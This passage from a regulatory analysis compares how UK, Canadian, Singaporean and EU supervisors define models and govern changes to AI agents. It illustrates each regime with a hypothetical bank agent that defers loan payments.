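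The hardship agent fits this definition much more easily than the American one. Its reply and its decision to defer can both count as qualitative output, so nobody has to argue about token probabilities. A bank that wanted to keep the agent off its model inventory would have only one argument left, and it is fairly weak. In the background to SS1/23, the PRA describes the output of models as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and describes using a model as basing a business decision on that output. The bank could argue that the agent's deferral is the decision itself, not an output used to make one. But an agent that only recommended deferrals to a loan officer would clearly be a model, and it would be odd if the bank could take the agent out of scope by removing the loan officer.

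The PRA also has expectations for rule-based methods that fall outside its definition of a model. If such a method is complex and has a material bearing on business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model risk management. The PRA's examples include electronic trading systems and systems that detect financial crime. For simpler methods, it expects "sound and clearly documented management controls". The script that defers one payment whenever the default-risk model returns less than 10% would need only those controls. If the bank built up several hundred such rules that interact, it would have to consider applying parts of its model risk management too. Whether a method counts as a model therefore matters less in Britain than in the United States, because British banks are expected to control it either way.

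However, SS1/23 covers few firms. It applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models instead of the regulators' standard formulas. It excludes banks without that permission, UK branches of foreign banks, credit unions and insurers. SS1/23 therefore covers the hardship agent at a large bank but not at a small online lender, and it doesn't cover the claims agent at any insurer. The PRA had proposed to cover all UK banks, but narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled its definition of smaller, simpler firms. It still says that firms of every size should manage the risks of their models.

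The PRA expects a UK-headquartered group covered by SS1/23 to apply it to overseas branches and subsidiaries too. If such a group ran the hardship agent in an American subsidiary, the US guidance would exclude the agent, but the PRA would expect the group to manage it as a model.

### When small changes add up

The PRA calls a model dynamic if it can "adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs". Banks should retest any model after a material change, and for dynamic models this includes material changes that build up over time. The test compares the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes.

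Some banks objected to an earlier draft because they thought that automatically recalculating the performance tests for models that recalibrate themselves would take too much computing, particularly for trading models. The PRA responded by merging this expectation into its general expectation on model changes, but it kept the main concern, that a series of immaterial recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

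Suppose the fraud model that refits itself every night blocked 1% of genuine payments when the bank validated it. Each refit raises that figure by 0.01 percentage points, and the bank treats a rise of 0.5 points as material. Comparing each version with the validated one would reveal a material change after 50 nights, when the model blocks 1.5% of genuine payments, but comparing it with the previous night's version never would. The PRA lets each bank define "material", so a bank has to choose both a threshold and a baseline, and the baseline can matter more.

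It is less clear whether an agent's notes make it a dynamic model, and the answer depends largely on what the bank has listed as the model. If the bank has listed the whole agent, the notes are part of the model, which changes autonomously whenever the agent writes a note. If it has listed only the language model, the notes are input data and the model has not changed. SS1/23 supports both readings, since it covers a "system" but also accepts qualitative inputs.

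A bank that takes the wider view could test the effect of the notes by running 1,000 past requests through the agent twice, once with the notes it had at validation and once with its current notes. The bank should compare individual decisions as well as totals, because both versions might grant 400 deferrals but differ on 120 customers, with 60 gaining relief and 60 losing it. It should also run the validated version a second time and compare those two runs, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If they differ on 20 cases, the notes probably account for most of the 120.

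### What supervisors and banks said about AI

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) met 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025 to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), don't mention agents, but several of the observations in them apply to agents.

Banks said they monitored riskier models more often, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. The PRA thought banks monitored AI models too infrequently, and warned that checks every six months may not show whether a dynamic model is still performing as expected. Even weekly checks might not be often enough for a busy hardship agent, because the agent that Shao and colleagues simulated became unsafe abruptly. Checking an agent after a set number of cases would probably work better than checking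 it on set dates.

The PRA also warned that a model can deteriorate too abruptly for the bank to repair it in time. It suggested that banks set measurable triggers for a new validation, approve a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, have a kill switch. For the hardship agent, the fallback could be the simple deferral script. The bank could instead send every request to staff, but only if it still employs enough people who know how to handle them.

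Other observations suggest that banks have trouble with much simpler systems. Some had a policy of rating every AI model as at least medium complexity, but listed AI models as low complexity in their inventories. The PRA also criticised popular tools for explaining a model's predictions, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed. These tools assume that the inputs are independent, and can rank them wrongly when they are not. A borrower's income and employment history are related, so the tools could mislead a validator even about the default-risk model, the easiest part of the agent to check.

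The Bank of England held three further roundtables in late 2025, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers. According to the Bank's February 2026 summary, participants supported the PRA's approach, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several said that the traditional approach to validation "wouldn't be sustainable in its current form" as generative and agentic systems spread. Under that approach, validators try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which participants no longer thought tenable for the most complex models. They also doubted that a human could stay involved in every decision an agent makes. Several wanted to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

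There is some tension between the praise and the complaint. Banks like SS1/23 because it leaves methods largely to them, so in principle they could adopt better ones. But the PRA expects an independent review of every model to cover all its components and assess the soundness of its underlying theory, and a bank can do little of either for a rented language model. If validators rely on testing and limits instead, supervisors will have to accept that as enough, and the PRA has not clearly said that it will. The participants were also regulated firms talking to their own supervisor, and had an interest in keeping the rules flexible.

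### The FCA looks at what an agent does

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is aimed at financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It addresses scope without defining a model. UK law requires a company to get authorisation before carrying on certain financial activities, and the FCA applies this requirement to agents based on what they do.

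Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that don't just provide information but also start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice. A company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA says it will intervene if necessary where firms offer regulated services without permission.

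A product can also come into scope after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that need authorisation. For instance, the developer of an app that explains loan terms might add a tool that submits loan applications, which may be credit broking, and then another that makes repayments, which may be a payment service. These tools may make the product regulated even though its language model has not changed.

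Edited instructions might do the same if they tell the app to recommend a loan rather than describe several. Memory makes the boundary harder to find, because an app that remembers a user's debts and income may gradually move from general information towards personal advice without its developer adding anything. The FCA acknowledges that the personalised context language models carry can make the legal questions harder (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). It is also considering whether some AI services are beginning to resemble regulated advice, as part of a wider study of AI in retail finance described by the law firm Freeths in *FCA’s Mills Review*. The FCA plans to keep assessing agentic services as they change, so a developer can't rely on the answer it got at launch.

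The bank that runs the hardship agent already has its licence, so accountability for the agent's mistakes matters more to it than licensing. The FCA holds the bank and its senior managers responsible, whether the bank built the agent or bought it. Albu adds that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls work in real time and under stress. Existing rules on the treatment of customers also apply. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives.

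A customer may also use her own agent to ask for relief. The FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise such agents, what the customer has consented to and what her agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and who is liable if one goes wrong. According to Business Quarter, the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes approving each transaction or letting an agent act within set limits. The bank's hardship agent would therefore need to check more than the account holder's identity, and might have to find out whether the customer's agent has authority to accept a deferral that adds interest to her loan.

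The FCA has supplemented its principles with examples of good practice and areas for improvement in *AI in financial services* (2026), first published in October. It drew them from its supervision, its contact with industry and firms' trials in its AI Lab. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) says the examples help firms apply the existing framework. The warning most relevant to the change question is about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). A bank would clearly be relying too much on a vendor if it accepted the vendor's assurance that an update is harmless without testing the agent on its own cases. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that the FCA thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The hardship agent's three-payment cap is one such limit.

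### How much autonomy firms allow so far

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey the Bank ran with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

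Most of these agents have little freedom. Of the firms, 80% used them to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. The hardship agent probably belongs in the 22% group, because larger deferrals go to a human. Its task is unusual, though, since no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive actions such as starting payments, trading or approving outcomes for customers.

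DIGIT also reports that 94% of the firms had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Yet both regulators rely heavily on firms to notice when their own systems change. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, so more than half of these systems can change on a vendor's schedule. The figure was 35% two years earlier, though the regulators caution against direct comparison with earlier surveys because the respondents differed.

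### The hardship agent and the five changes

The table assumes a large bank that SS1/23 covers and that has decided its agent is a model.

| Change | What the regulators expect | What the bank decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained default-risk model | New tests if the change is material; an inventory that shows which models depend on each other | What is material, and whether a refit also calls for tests of the agent |
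| Vendor's update | Validation of the bank's own use, and monitoring against its own outcomes | How to detect unannounced updates, and how much evidence to demand from the vendor |
| Edited instructions | New tests if the edit materially changes the model | Whether instructions are part of the model, and which edits are material |
| New tool or permission | A use that still fits the model's purpose; an understanding of the agent's autonomy | Whether the agent now belongs in a higher risk tier |
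| Memory built up in use | New tests once small changes add up to a material one | The baseline, the threshold and how often to compare |

The PRA wants a comparison of results before and after a material change. This can be difficult when a vendor updates a model, because the bank may no longer have access to the old version. The bank can prepare by regularly running a fixed set of cases and keeping the answers as a record of the old version.

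The PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that vendor models have been validated to the bank's own standards. It accepts that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information, but says the documentation must be detailed enough for the bank to validate its own use of the model. The bank again decides how much detail that takes for a language model. One bank might accept the vendor's published test results, while another might require much more before letting the agent act alone.

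SS1/23 offers better guidance on permissions than on instructions or notes. Banks must sort their models into risk tiers, partly by the size of the exposure and the number of customers affected, and the tier determines how closely they validate and monitor each model. If 10,000 customers a year defer as many £500 monthly payments as the agent allows, raising the limit from three payments to six increases the total deferred from £15 million to £30 million. A change that looks trivial in a settings file can therefore move the agent into a higher tier, but only if someone tells the team that assigns the tiers.

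### Is deferral a good approach?

The regulators' main argument for deferral is that technology moves too fast for detailed rules. The FCA says it wants firms to have the flexibility to adapt and does not plan extra regulations for AI. Experience since 2023 partly supports this argument. The PRA wrote SS1/23 before banks were deploying agents widely, yet its definition covers them reasonably well, and its passage on dynamic models addresses a real problem with memory. When the PRA thought banks were monitoring AI too rarely, it could say so in a set of slides without amending anything. The US agencies, by contrast, had to decide whether to cover agents when they rewrote their guidance, and they left agents out.

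Principles also let a bank match its controls to its own systems. It can spend more on validating an agent that alters loans than on one that only drafts replies. Firms evidently value this flexibility. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, argued against introducing further regulation or guidance on agents prematurely, and wanted any supervisory expectations to target "specific points of genuine uncertainty".

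The disadvantage is that firms may define the model differently for the same system. One bank could list the whole agent as a model and test it after a significant edit to its instructions. Another could list only the language model, treat instructions and notes as inputs, and test again only when the vendor changes the model. Both could cite SS1/23. If their agents then drifted in the same way, the first bank might detect the drift while the second missed it, and customers would have no way of knowing which approach their bank took. Disagreement about whether an identical agent has changed can't be justified by proportionality, which only supports different amounts of testing.

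Firms also face the risk that supervisors will judge them with hindsight. Suppose the agent's notes slowly make it more generous, and customers end up owing more interest because of deferrals they didn't need. Afterwards, a chart of deferrals will show a steady rise. It will seem obvious that the bank should have chosen a lower threshold, and the harm may look much more "foreseeable" than it did at the time. A bank can protect itself to some extent by recording why it chose its threshold, and SS1/23 helps by setting an expectation that banks assess their own practices at least once a year and document the findings. But a record that the bank considered the question doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will agree with its choice.

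Uncertainty of this kind can make risk teams cautious. Participants told the Bank of England that second-line functions, the teams that check the work of business units, were approaching AI carefully and might be delaying its use. They attributed this partly to a shortage of expertise and partly to a wish to demonstrate compliance comprehensively, but disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. Caution hasn't stopped adoption in general, since 80% of the survey's detailed respondents already use agents. The low figure for sensitive actions could mean that risk teams are blocking useful systems or that they are right to wait, and the survey doesn't show which.

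Firms have mostly asked for clarification, not more rules. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that the lobby group's members want "targeted clarity" on how the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers apply to particular uses of AI. Some participants in the Bank's roundtables suggested that supervisors share examples of good and bad practice, and the FCA has since published some. Examples reduce the risk that supervisors will judge firms in hindsight, because firms can see in advance what supervisors dislike. But examples can also become rules in practice, as American banks found with SR 11-7. A bank may then copy an example that doesn't suit its agent because copying is safer than explaining a different choice.

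Deferring to firms seems better than excluding agents. A covered bank has to identify its models and name a senior manager accountable for how it manages their risks, which gives a validator a good reason to ask about the hardship agent. But the approach depends on firms noticing change, and only about half of those in the survey reported ongoing monitoring. The PRA could improve the approach considerably, without detailed rules, by saying whether an agent's instructions and notes are part of the model and by recommending that banks measure drift from the last validated version. It has an opportunity to do so, because two deputy governors of the Bank, Breeden and Woods (2026), told ministers in a letter on 1 April 2026 that they intended to build on SS1/23 during the year, using what they had learned about good practice. They were also keeping under review whether AI needed further guardrails.

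## Canada and Singapore: widening the definition to include AI

Canada and Singapore both name AI in their rules, which makes it hard for a firm to exclude an agent from them by arguing about the kind of output it produces. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, widened its existing definition of a model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, wrote separate guidelines for AI. Neither text has taken effect yet, so arguments for and against them rest on their wording and on what firms told the regulators.

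### Canada: anything that generates results

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model covers any use of assumptions or statistics, including AI and machine learning, that "processes input data to generate results". "Results" is a very broad term. The previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall.

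The hardship agent easily meets this definition, since an altered loan, a reply and a note are all results. A decision is also a result, so a Canadian bank could not exclude the agent by arguing, as a British bank might try to, that a deferral is a decision and not an output used to make one. OSFI still reflects the older view when it describes a model's user as someone who relies on its outputs "to inform business decisions", and the agent has no such user when it defers a payment by itself. This is a weak reason to exclude the agent, because OSFI lists autonomous decision-making among the things firms should monitor.

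The definition probably also covers the script that defers one payment whenever the default-risk model returns less than 10%. The source of the 10% threshold matters under the US guidance but not under OSFI's, which accepts "judgmental" assumptions.

E-23 also applies to more firms than its British counterpart. OSFI wrote the 2017 version for deposit-taking institutions, but the new one covers life insurers, property and casualty insurers, trust and loan companies, and the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. The same guideline therefore applies to an insurer's claims agent and a bank's hardship agent.

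### Changes that need a review in Canada

OSFI expects a firm to review a model when it changes the model's "algorithms, parameters, or supporting operational components". Significant data changes and breaches of performance limits also call for a review. Refitting the default-risk model clearly qualifies because it changes the model's parameters. OSFI doesn't mention instructions, tools or permissions, but they most naturally count as supporting operational components. A higher deferral limit should also lead the bank to update the agent's risk rating, which OSFI expects whenever a model materially changes "in substance or usage".

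OSFI gives less detail about models that change themselves. It wants monitoring to include processes for "autonomous re-parametrization", which means a model resetting its own parameters, but doesn't describe those processes. The term clearly covers the fraud model that refits itself every night, but it fits the hardship agent's notes badly because they change the agent's decisions without changing any parameter.

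Firms raised this problem during the consultation, asking how to get approval for modifications to a model that is always changing. In the letter it published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI replied that firms should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, and should obtain approval before they implement a model change. If the hardship agent handles 50 cases a day and writes a note after each, nobody can approve every note in advance. As with the fraud model, the bank would instead have to approve the procedure (here, the agent's rules for writing and deleting notes) and set a limit on drift.

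OSFI was stricter about vendors. It did not grant firms the grace period they requested to validate a vendor's update after deploying it. A firm may still have an exceptions policy that allows "limited and specific applications" before validation is complete. A bank that uses a dated snapshot can comply by testing the new snapshot before switching, but a bank that uses an alias can't, because the update reaches its customers before the bank can test it. E-23 therefore gives banks a strong reason to use snapshots, although these don't rule out unannounced changes. OSFI also made no allowance for vendors that refuse to share documentation. It left firms responsible for getting enough, though a mid-sized insurer will probably have little leverage over a frontier AI company.

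### Singapore: guidelines for AI as such

MAS published a draft in November 2025 and the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. That includes AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle start a year later. The draft included the inventory in the risk management systems. If the final guidelines do the same, a bank will have to list its agent a year before MAS expects the bank to meet the standards for testing and monitoring.

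The guidelines are final, but Tan adds that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

Bird & Bird's *Singapore* explains that the draft defined an AI model to include methods that turn assumptions and input data into decisions or recommendations as well as estimates. The hardship agent would meet this definition without any argument about token probabilities. MAS used "AI" to mean a model, a system or a use case, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), an earlier MAS information paper, defined these three terms separately. In the hardship example, the language model is a model, the agent with its tools and notes is a system, and deciding on relief for borrowers is a use case.

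The draft asked firms to rate AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The hardship agent would rate high on all three, since it alters customers' loans, chooses its own steps and acts alone up to its limit. The bank also can't pass responsibility to the vendor, because firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

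The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 member firms, thought the draft still relied on the assumptions of traditional machine learning. ASIFMA (2026) called the draft's expectation that results be reproducible unrealistic, particularly for models that continuously update. To reproduce a deferral the hardship agent made in March, the bank would need the same language model, which the vendor may have retired, and the instructions, tool outputs and notes as they stood that day. Even then, the model might answer differently.

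ASIFMA also asked what MAS meant by a "kill switch", and whether a narrower control would sometimes be enough. It probably would be for the hardship agent. The bank could cut the agent's access to the loan system but let it keep answering questions, so that customers in hardship still get a reply.

### What an inventory entry for an agent should contain

The most immediate benefit of including AI agents in the definition is that firms have to keep a record of them. OSFI expects a firm to record at least six facts about every model it identifies, including the owner, developer, origin and risk rating, and another eleven if the model's risk is more than negligible. A validator with a question about the hardship agent can then use the record to find out whom to ask.

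OSFI evidently designed the fields for something like the default-risk model. Several of them are hard to fill in for an agent.

| OSFI's field | Default-risk model | Hardship agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The bank's analysts | The vendor, the bank's staff and, for the notes, the agent itself |
| Version | One number | One for the language model, perhaps one for the instructions, none for the notes |
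| Date of deployment | The day the current version went live | A different date for each part |
| Dependencies | Data feeds | The language model, the default-risk model, the loan system and the customer file |
| Approved uses | Estimating the probability of default | Deferring up to three payments, and replying to customers |
| Next review | A date | A date, or a number of cases |

A bank also has to decide how many inventory entries to make. ASIFMA complained that the draft didn't say whether firms should list several agents on one underlying system separately, which could lead to "an unmanageable inventory". Suppose a bank runs 40 agents on the same language model. A single entry for the language model is simpler, but it would give the same risk rating to an agent that drafts marketing emails and one that alters loans. Forty unconnected entries would let the bank rate each agent appropriately,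 but when the vendor updates the language model, someone has to work out which agents to test again.

The confusion extends beyond Singapore. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviewed regulators' and standards bodies' definitions of "AI model" and "AI system", and traced most of them to a few sources, notably a standard AI textbook. ASIFMA wanted MAS to stop using "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably and to adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system. That definition, which Deeth Williams Wall (2026) quotes in its advice on E-23, covers systems that produce decisions, including those that adapt after deployment. Under it, the whole hardship agent would count as one system, but a bank would still need a way to record the parts.

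The best solution is probably to give each use its own entry and link it to separate entries for the shared parts. OSFI's field for dependencies already allows this, and its letter adds that a review of a third-party model should include the "feeder models" that supply its inputs. The bank would list the hardship agent once, with its own owner and rating, and link it to the language model and the default-risk model. It could then use the links to find all 40 agents when the vendor updates the language model, and to find the agents that call the default-risk model when that model is refitted.

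The hardship agent's entry would also need facts that OSFI doesn't list: the version of its instructions, each tool with the limits on its use, and who can change them. For the notes, the bank could record what the agent may write, keep a dated copy of them all, and record when it last compared the agent's decisions with and without them. Without these details, the entry could stay unchanged while the agent became much more generous.

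ASIFMA also asked for guidance on chains of agents, including how risks grow as one agent passes work to another. Links between entries help a bank see such a chain, but they don't show how an error in one agent affects the next. The bank has to test the agents together to find that out.

### Trivial tools and risk ratings

Critics of a wide definition usually object that it covers harmless tools. ASIFMA called the scope of MAS's draft "overly broad" and feared that firms would need full AI governance for low-impact internal tools. Canadian firms told OSFI much the same and asked whether they could exclude uses such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI kept the definition "intentionally broad" and replied that firms could handle such cases through their risk ratings, since only models that carry risk need to be inventoried and fully governed.

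The reply is mostly right about the workload. Suppose 2,000 tools at a bank meet the definition and 1,900 of them are trivial. If a full validation takes 100 hours, validating the trivial tools would occupy about 100 people for a year. If rating a tool and recording the six basic facts takes half an hour, the trivial tools would take 950 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. A large bank can spare that time, but a small insurer with fewer tools and no model risk team may find even the sorting a burden.

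But ratings only help if firms assign them honestly, and a team that wants to launch an agent has a reason to rate it low. The PRA found that some British banks listed AI models as low complexity despite their own policies. OSFI guards against some of this by expecting firms to have a "robust process" for approving and tracking exemptions.

Most of ASIFMA's members opposed using complexity as a main criterion, and the association argued that classifying every agent as complex makes the criterion less useful. A simple model can do clients serious harm while a complicated internal tool does none. The OCC's framework also gives less weight to technical sophistication. Complexity still deserves some weight, though, because a bank is less likely to find the faults in a complex system before its customers do. OSFI's approach seems about right, since it counts complexity or level of autonomy as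 one of several factors, alongside customer impact.

The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, raised a more basic objection, telling MAS that existing technology-neutral rules can already handle AI and that detailed rules for AI alone could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. It preferred the practical resources that MAS was developing with the industry. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, these include a handbook and case studies that MAS released in March 2026. The objection applies much less to Canada, because OSFI's *Backgrounder* describes E-23 as covering all types of models regardless of technology. Singapore's approach is awkward here because the deferral script probably isn't AI under it, although the script alters loans just as the agent does. In Canada, the script is a model. Existing rules on fair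 treatment and cybersecurity apply to both the script and the agent, but they don't by themselves require a firm to know how many agents it has.

The best argument for a wide definition is that a trivial tool can become risky when its use changes. A bank might reasonably give a helpdesk bot the lowest rating while it only answers staff questions about passwords. If someone later lets it reset those passwords, a person who tricks the bot could get into the loan system. If the bank uses a wide definition, the bot already has an owner, who should update its rating when its use changes. A bank with a narrow definition may never have listed the bot, and the new permission might not prompt anyone to look at it.

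## European internal capital models: sorting changes by size before they are made

Regulators in Britain, Canada and Singapore mostly let each firm decide which changes to its models are material. European Union law gives firms less choice over internal capital models. Banks and insurers can use these models, with their supervisor's permission, instead of a standard formula to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is the part of a firm's funding that absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders lose anything. It is expensive, so firms want their models to produce a low figure. If the law covered only the initial approval, a bank could get a cautious model approved and then adjust it until the figure fell.

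The rules apply to whatever model the supervisor has approved, so the scope question hardly arises, and almost all the difficulty is in the change question.

### Three classes of change at a bank

A bank's capital requirement for its loans depends on its risk-weighted assets. The bank multiplies each loan by a weight that rises with the loan's risk, so a €100,000 loan with a 50% weight counts as €50,000. It needs capital of at least 8% of the weighted total, plus buffers. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank's own models estimate each borrower's probability of default, which helps determine the weight. The default-risk model that the hardship agent calls could well be one of these models, since banks are expected under EU law to rely on the same ratings in credit decisions.

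The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these models into three classes.

| Class | What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted assets that puts a change in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission ("material" changes) | Wait for the supervisor's approval | 1.5% of the whole group's total for credit risk, or 15% of the part the model covers |
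| Prior notice | Notify the supervisor at least two months ahead | 5% of the part the model covers |
| Later notice | Report the change afterwards, at least once a year | Any smaller fall, or none |

The regulation also lists changes that need permission or prior notice whatever their size. For example, a new definition of default always needs permission, and a new source of data needs at least prior notice. A bank that is unsure must choose the stricter class. Supervisors can use the two months to challenge the bank's choice, according to *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), a proposed revision from the European Banking Authority, which drafts technical rules for EU banks.

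The thresholds apply only to decreases in risk-weighted assets, so a change that raises those assets by 30% crosses none of them. This is because the supervisor's main worry is that a bank will hold too little capital.

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025), a newer regulation has applied to models of market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, since 3 November 2025. It requires banks to tell supervisors about even non-material changes four weeks in advance, so no class of changes can be reported afterwards.

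### A retrained model

Suppose a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, of which €10 billion comes from consumer loans that its default-risk model rates. The bank retrains the model on newer data and runs the old and new versions on the same loans as of the same date, as the regulation requires. Risk-weighted assets for these loans fall to €9.3 billion, a drop of 7% in the part the model covers and 0.35% in the bank's total. The 7% drop is above the 5% threshold but below the 15% one, and the 0.35% drop is below the 1.5% threshold, so on size alone the change belongs in the class for prior notice. If the bank goes ahead, its minimum capital requirement falls by €56 million (8% of €700 million).

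A change that caused the same 7% fall in a larger model would need permission. If the bank's mortgage model covers €60 billion of risk-weighted assets, a 7% fall is €4.2 billion, or 2.1% of the bank's total.

The consumer-loan model might also need permission because of the lists. One entry covers changes to a model's rating criteria, or to their weights, that significantly alter how it ranks borrowers or spreads them across rating grades. Each bank decides what counts as significant. If this bank has set its limit at 10% of borrowers changing grade and the retraining moves 18% of them, the bank has to wait for permission. This entry covers changes that would not show up in the capital figure, such as a retraining that raises the estimated risk of half the borrowers and lowers that of the other half.

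A bank has an incentive to choose a lenient class for a change. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, therefore expects a unit independent of the one that classified the change to confirm the result (ECB guide to internal models, 2026).

### What counts as one change

For years banks were unsure whether some data updates counted as model changes. A recital in the 2014 regulation excludes the "on-going alignment of the models to the calculation data-set used" from model changes, a phrase that is hard to interpret. The EBA's draft clarifies that re-estimating a model from new data changes it, even if nothing else is new, but running the approved model on this month's loans does not.

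The distinction works well for a default-risk model, because one customer's income does not affect the next customer's rating, but it works badly for the hardship agent's notes. Each note records one case but helps to decide others, so it is both input data and something like retraining.

Banks also may not split one material change into several smaller ones. Suppose the bank retrains its consumer-loan model twice, and each retraining lowers risk-weighted assets by 8%. Each would need only prior notice, but together they lower the figure by 15.4%, which is enough to require permission. If the bank planned both retrainings, it has plainly split a change. The case is less clear if the bank did the second only in response to new data. Under the EBA's draft, banks would have to assess modifications "of the same nature" as one change, unless they phase it in over more than a year under a plan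 they have notified to the supervisor. The EBA doesn't set a period over which banks should add up separate retrainings, although some banks asked to be able to set one.

Changes that offset each other cause a different problem. Suppose the bank makes two unrelated changes on the same day, one lowering the model's €10 billion figure by €1.8 billion and the other raising it by €1 billion. The net fall is 8%, but the first change alone lowers the figure by 18%. The ECB tells banks not to combine unrelated changes to reach a lower class. The EBA's draft seems to take the opposite approach, treating different modifications made simultaneously as one change, though the bank would have to report the effect of each. The ECB's approach seems better, because otherwise a bank could avoid the permission process by making offsetting changes on the same day.

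### The proposed revision, and why the thresholds are not enough

The EBA sent its draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The draft takes effect only if the Commission adopts it, and the ECB's June 2026 guide is still based on the existing regulation. The draft keeps the thresholds for changes to a model but greatly shortens the list of changes that always need permission. A switch from a simple linear model to a neural network would stay on the list. Adding a new risk factor would require only notification, unless the change crossed a threshold or fundamentally altered the model's ranking of borrowers.

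The EBA wants a shorter list because reviewing applications has left supervisors too little time to investigate problems they find themselves. Approval sometimes took several years, according to responses to the EBA's consultation. While they waited, banks had to keep using models with known faults, so the approval process itself added to the risk. On the day the EBA published its draft, the ECB also announced changes to make approvals faster and more predictable, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach*.

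The EBA considered relying much more heavily on the thresholds, and estimated that full reliance would have cut the number of changes classed as material by about 70%. It rejected this as unwarranted because some fundamental changes show their effect only at a different stage of the business cycle. A new model might produce the same risk-weighted assets as the old one in a good year and much lower ones in a recession. The EBA also considered lowering the thresholds, but found that this would mostly catch changes that needed no review. So even for capital models, which have an obvious figure to measure, the EBA wants a list of changes that need approval regardless of their measured effect.

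### Insurers agree the boundary in advance

The EU's Solvency II Directive (2009) requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%. An insurer that wants to use its own model to calculate this capital must also submit a model change policy, which specifies which future changes are major and which are minor. The supervisor approves both the model and the policy. After that, the insurer needs approval for major changes and for any change to the policy itself, but it can make minor changes without approval if it follows the policy. The later predetermined change control plan for medical devices uses a similar idea.

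Under Solvency II, each insurer proposes its own definition of a major change and has to persuade its supervisor to accept it, whereas every EU bank faces the same thresholds of 1.5%, 5% and 15%. This lets a storm insurer and a life insurer use different tests, but makes their model-change policies harder to compare. It also reduces the risk, which British banks face, that a change will be judged in hindsight, because the insurer and its supervisor have already agreed on what counts as major.

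The policy must also cover minor changes that add up to a major one. Suppose an insurer's policy defines a major change as one that lowers its capital requirement by 5% or more, and the insurer makes three changes that each lower it by 2%. Together they lower it by 5.9%, so the third should need approval even though it is no larger than the others. As with the fraud model that refits itself every night, this only works if the total change is measured from the last approved version.

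### Machine learning and how often a bank may retrain

The edition of the ECB's guide published on 28 July 2025 clarified how banks may use machine learning (ECB, 2025), and the 2026 edition keeps the same provisions on model changes. The ECB uses "machine learning" to mean complex statistical techniques that are hard to explain and that may have many parameters, represent highly non-linear relationships or need large amounts of data. It excludes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting defaults. Under the guide, banks should generally treat the initial switch from a traditional model to one that relies mostly on machine learning as a material change.

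The ECB sets no fixed interval for retraining. Banks must review their estimates at least once a year, and for some important models the ECB also wants an analysis every three years of whether newer data would materially change the results. A bank may conclude from these checks that a model doesn't need retraining.

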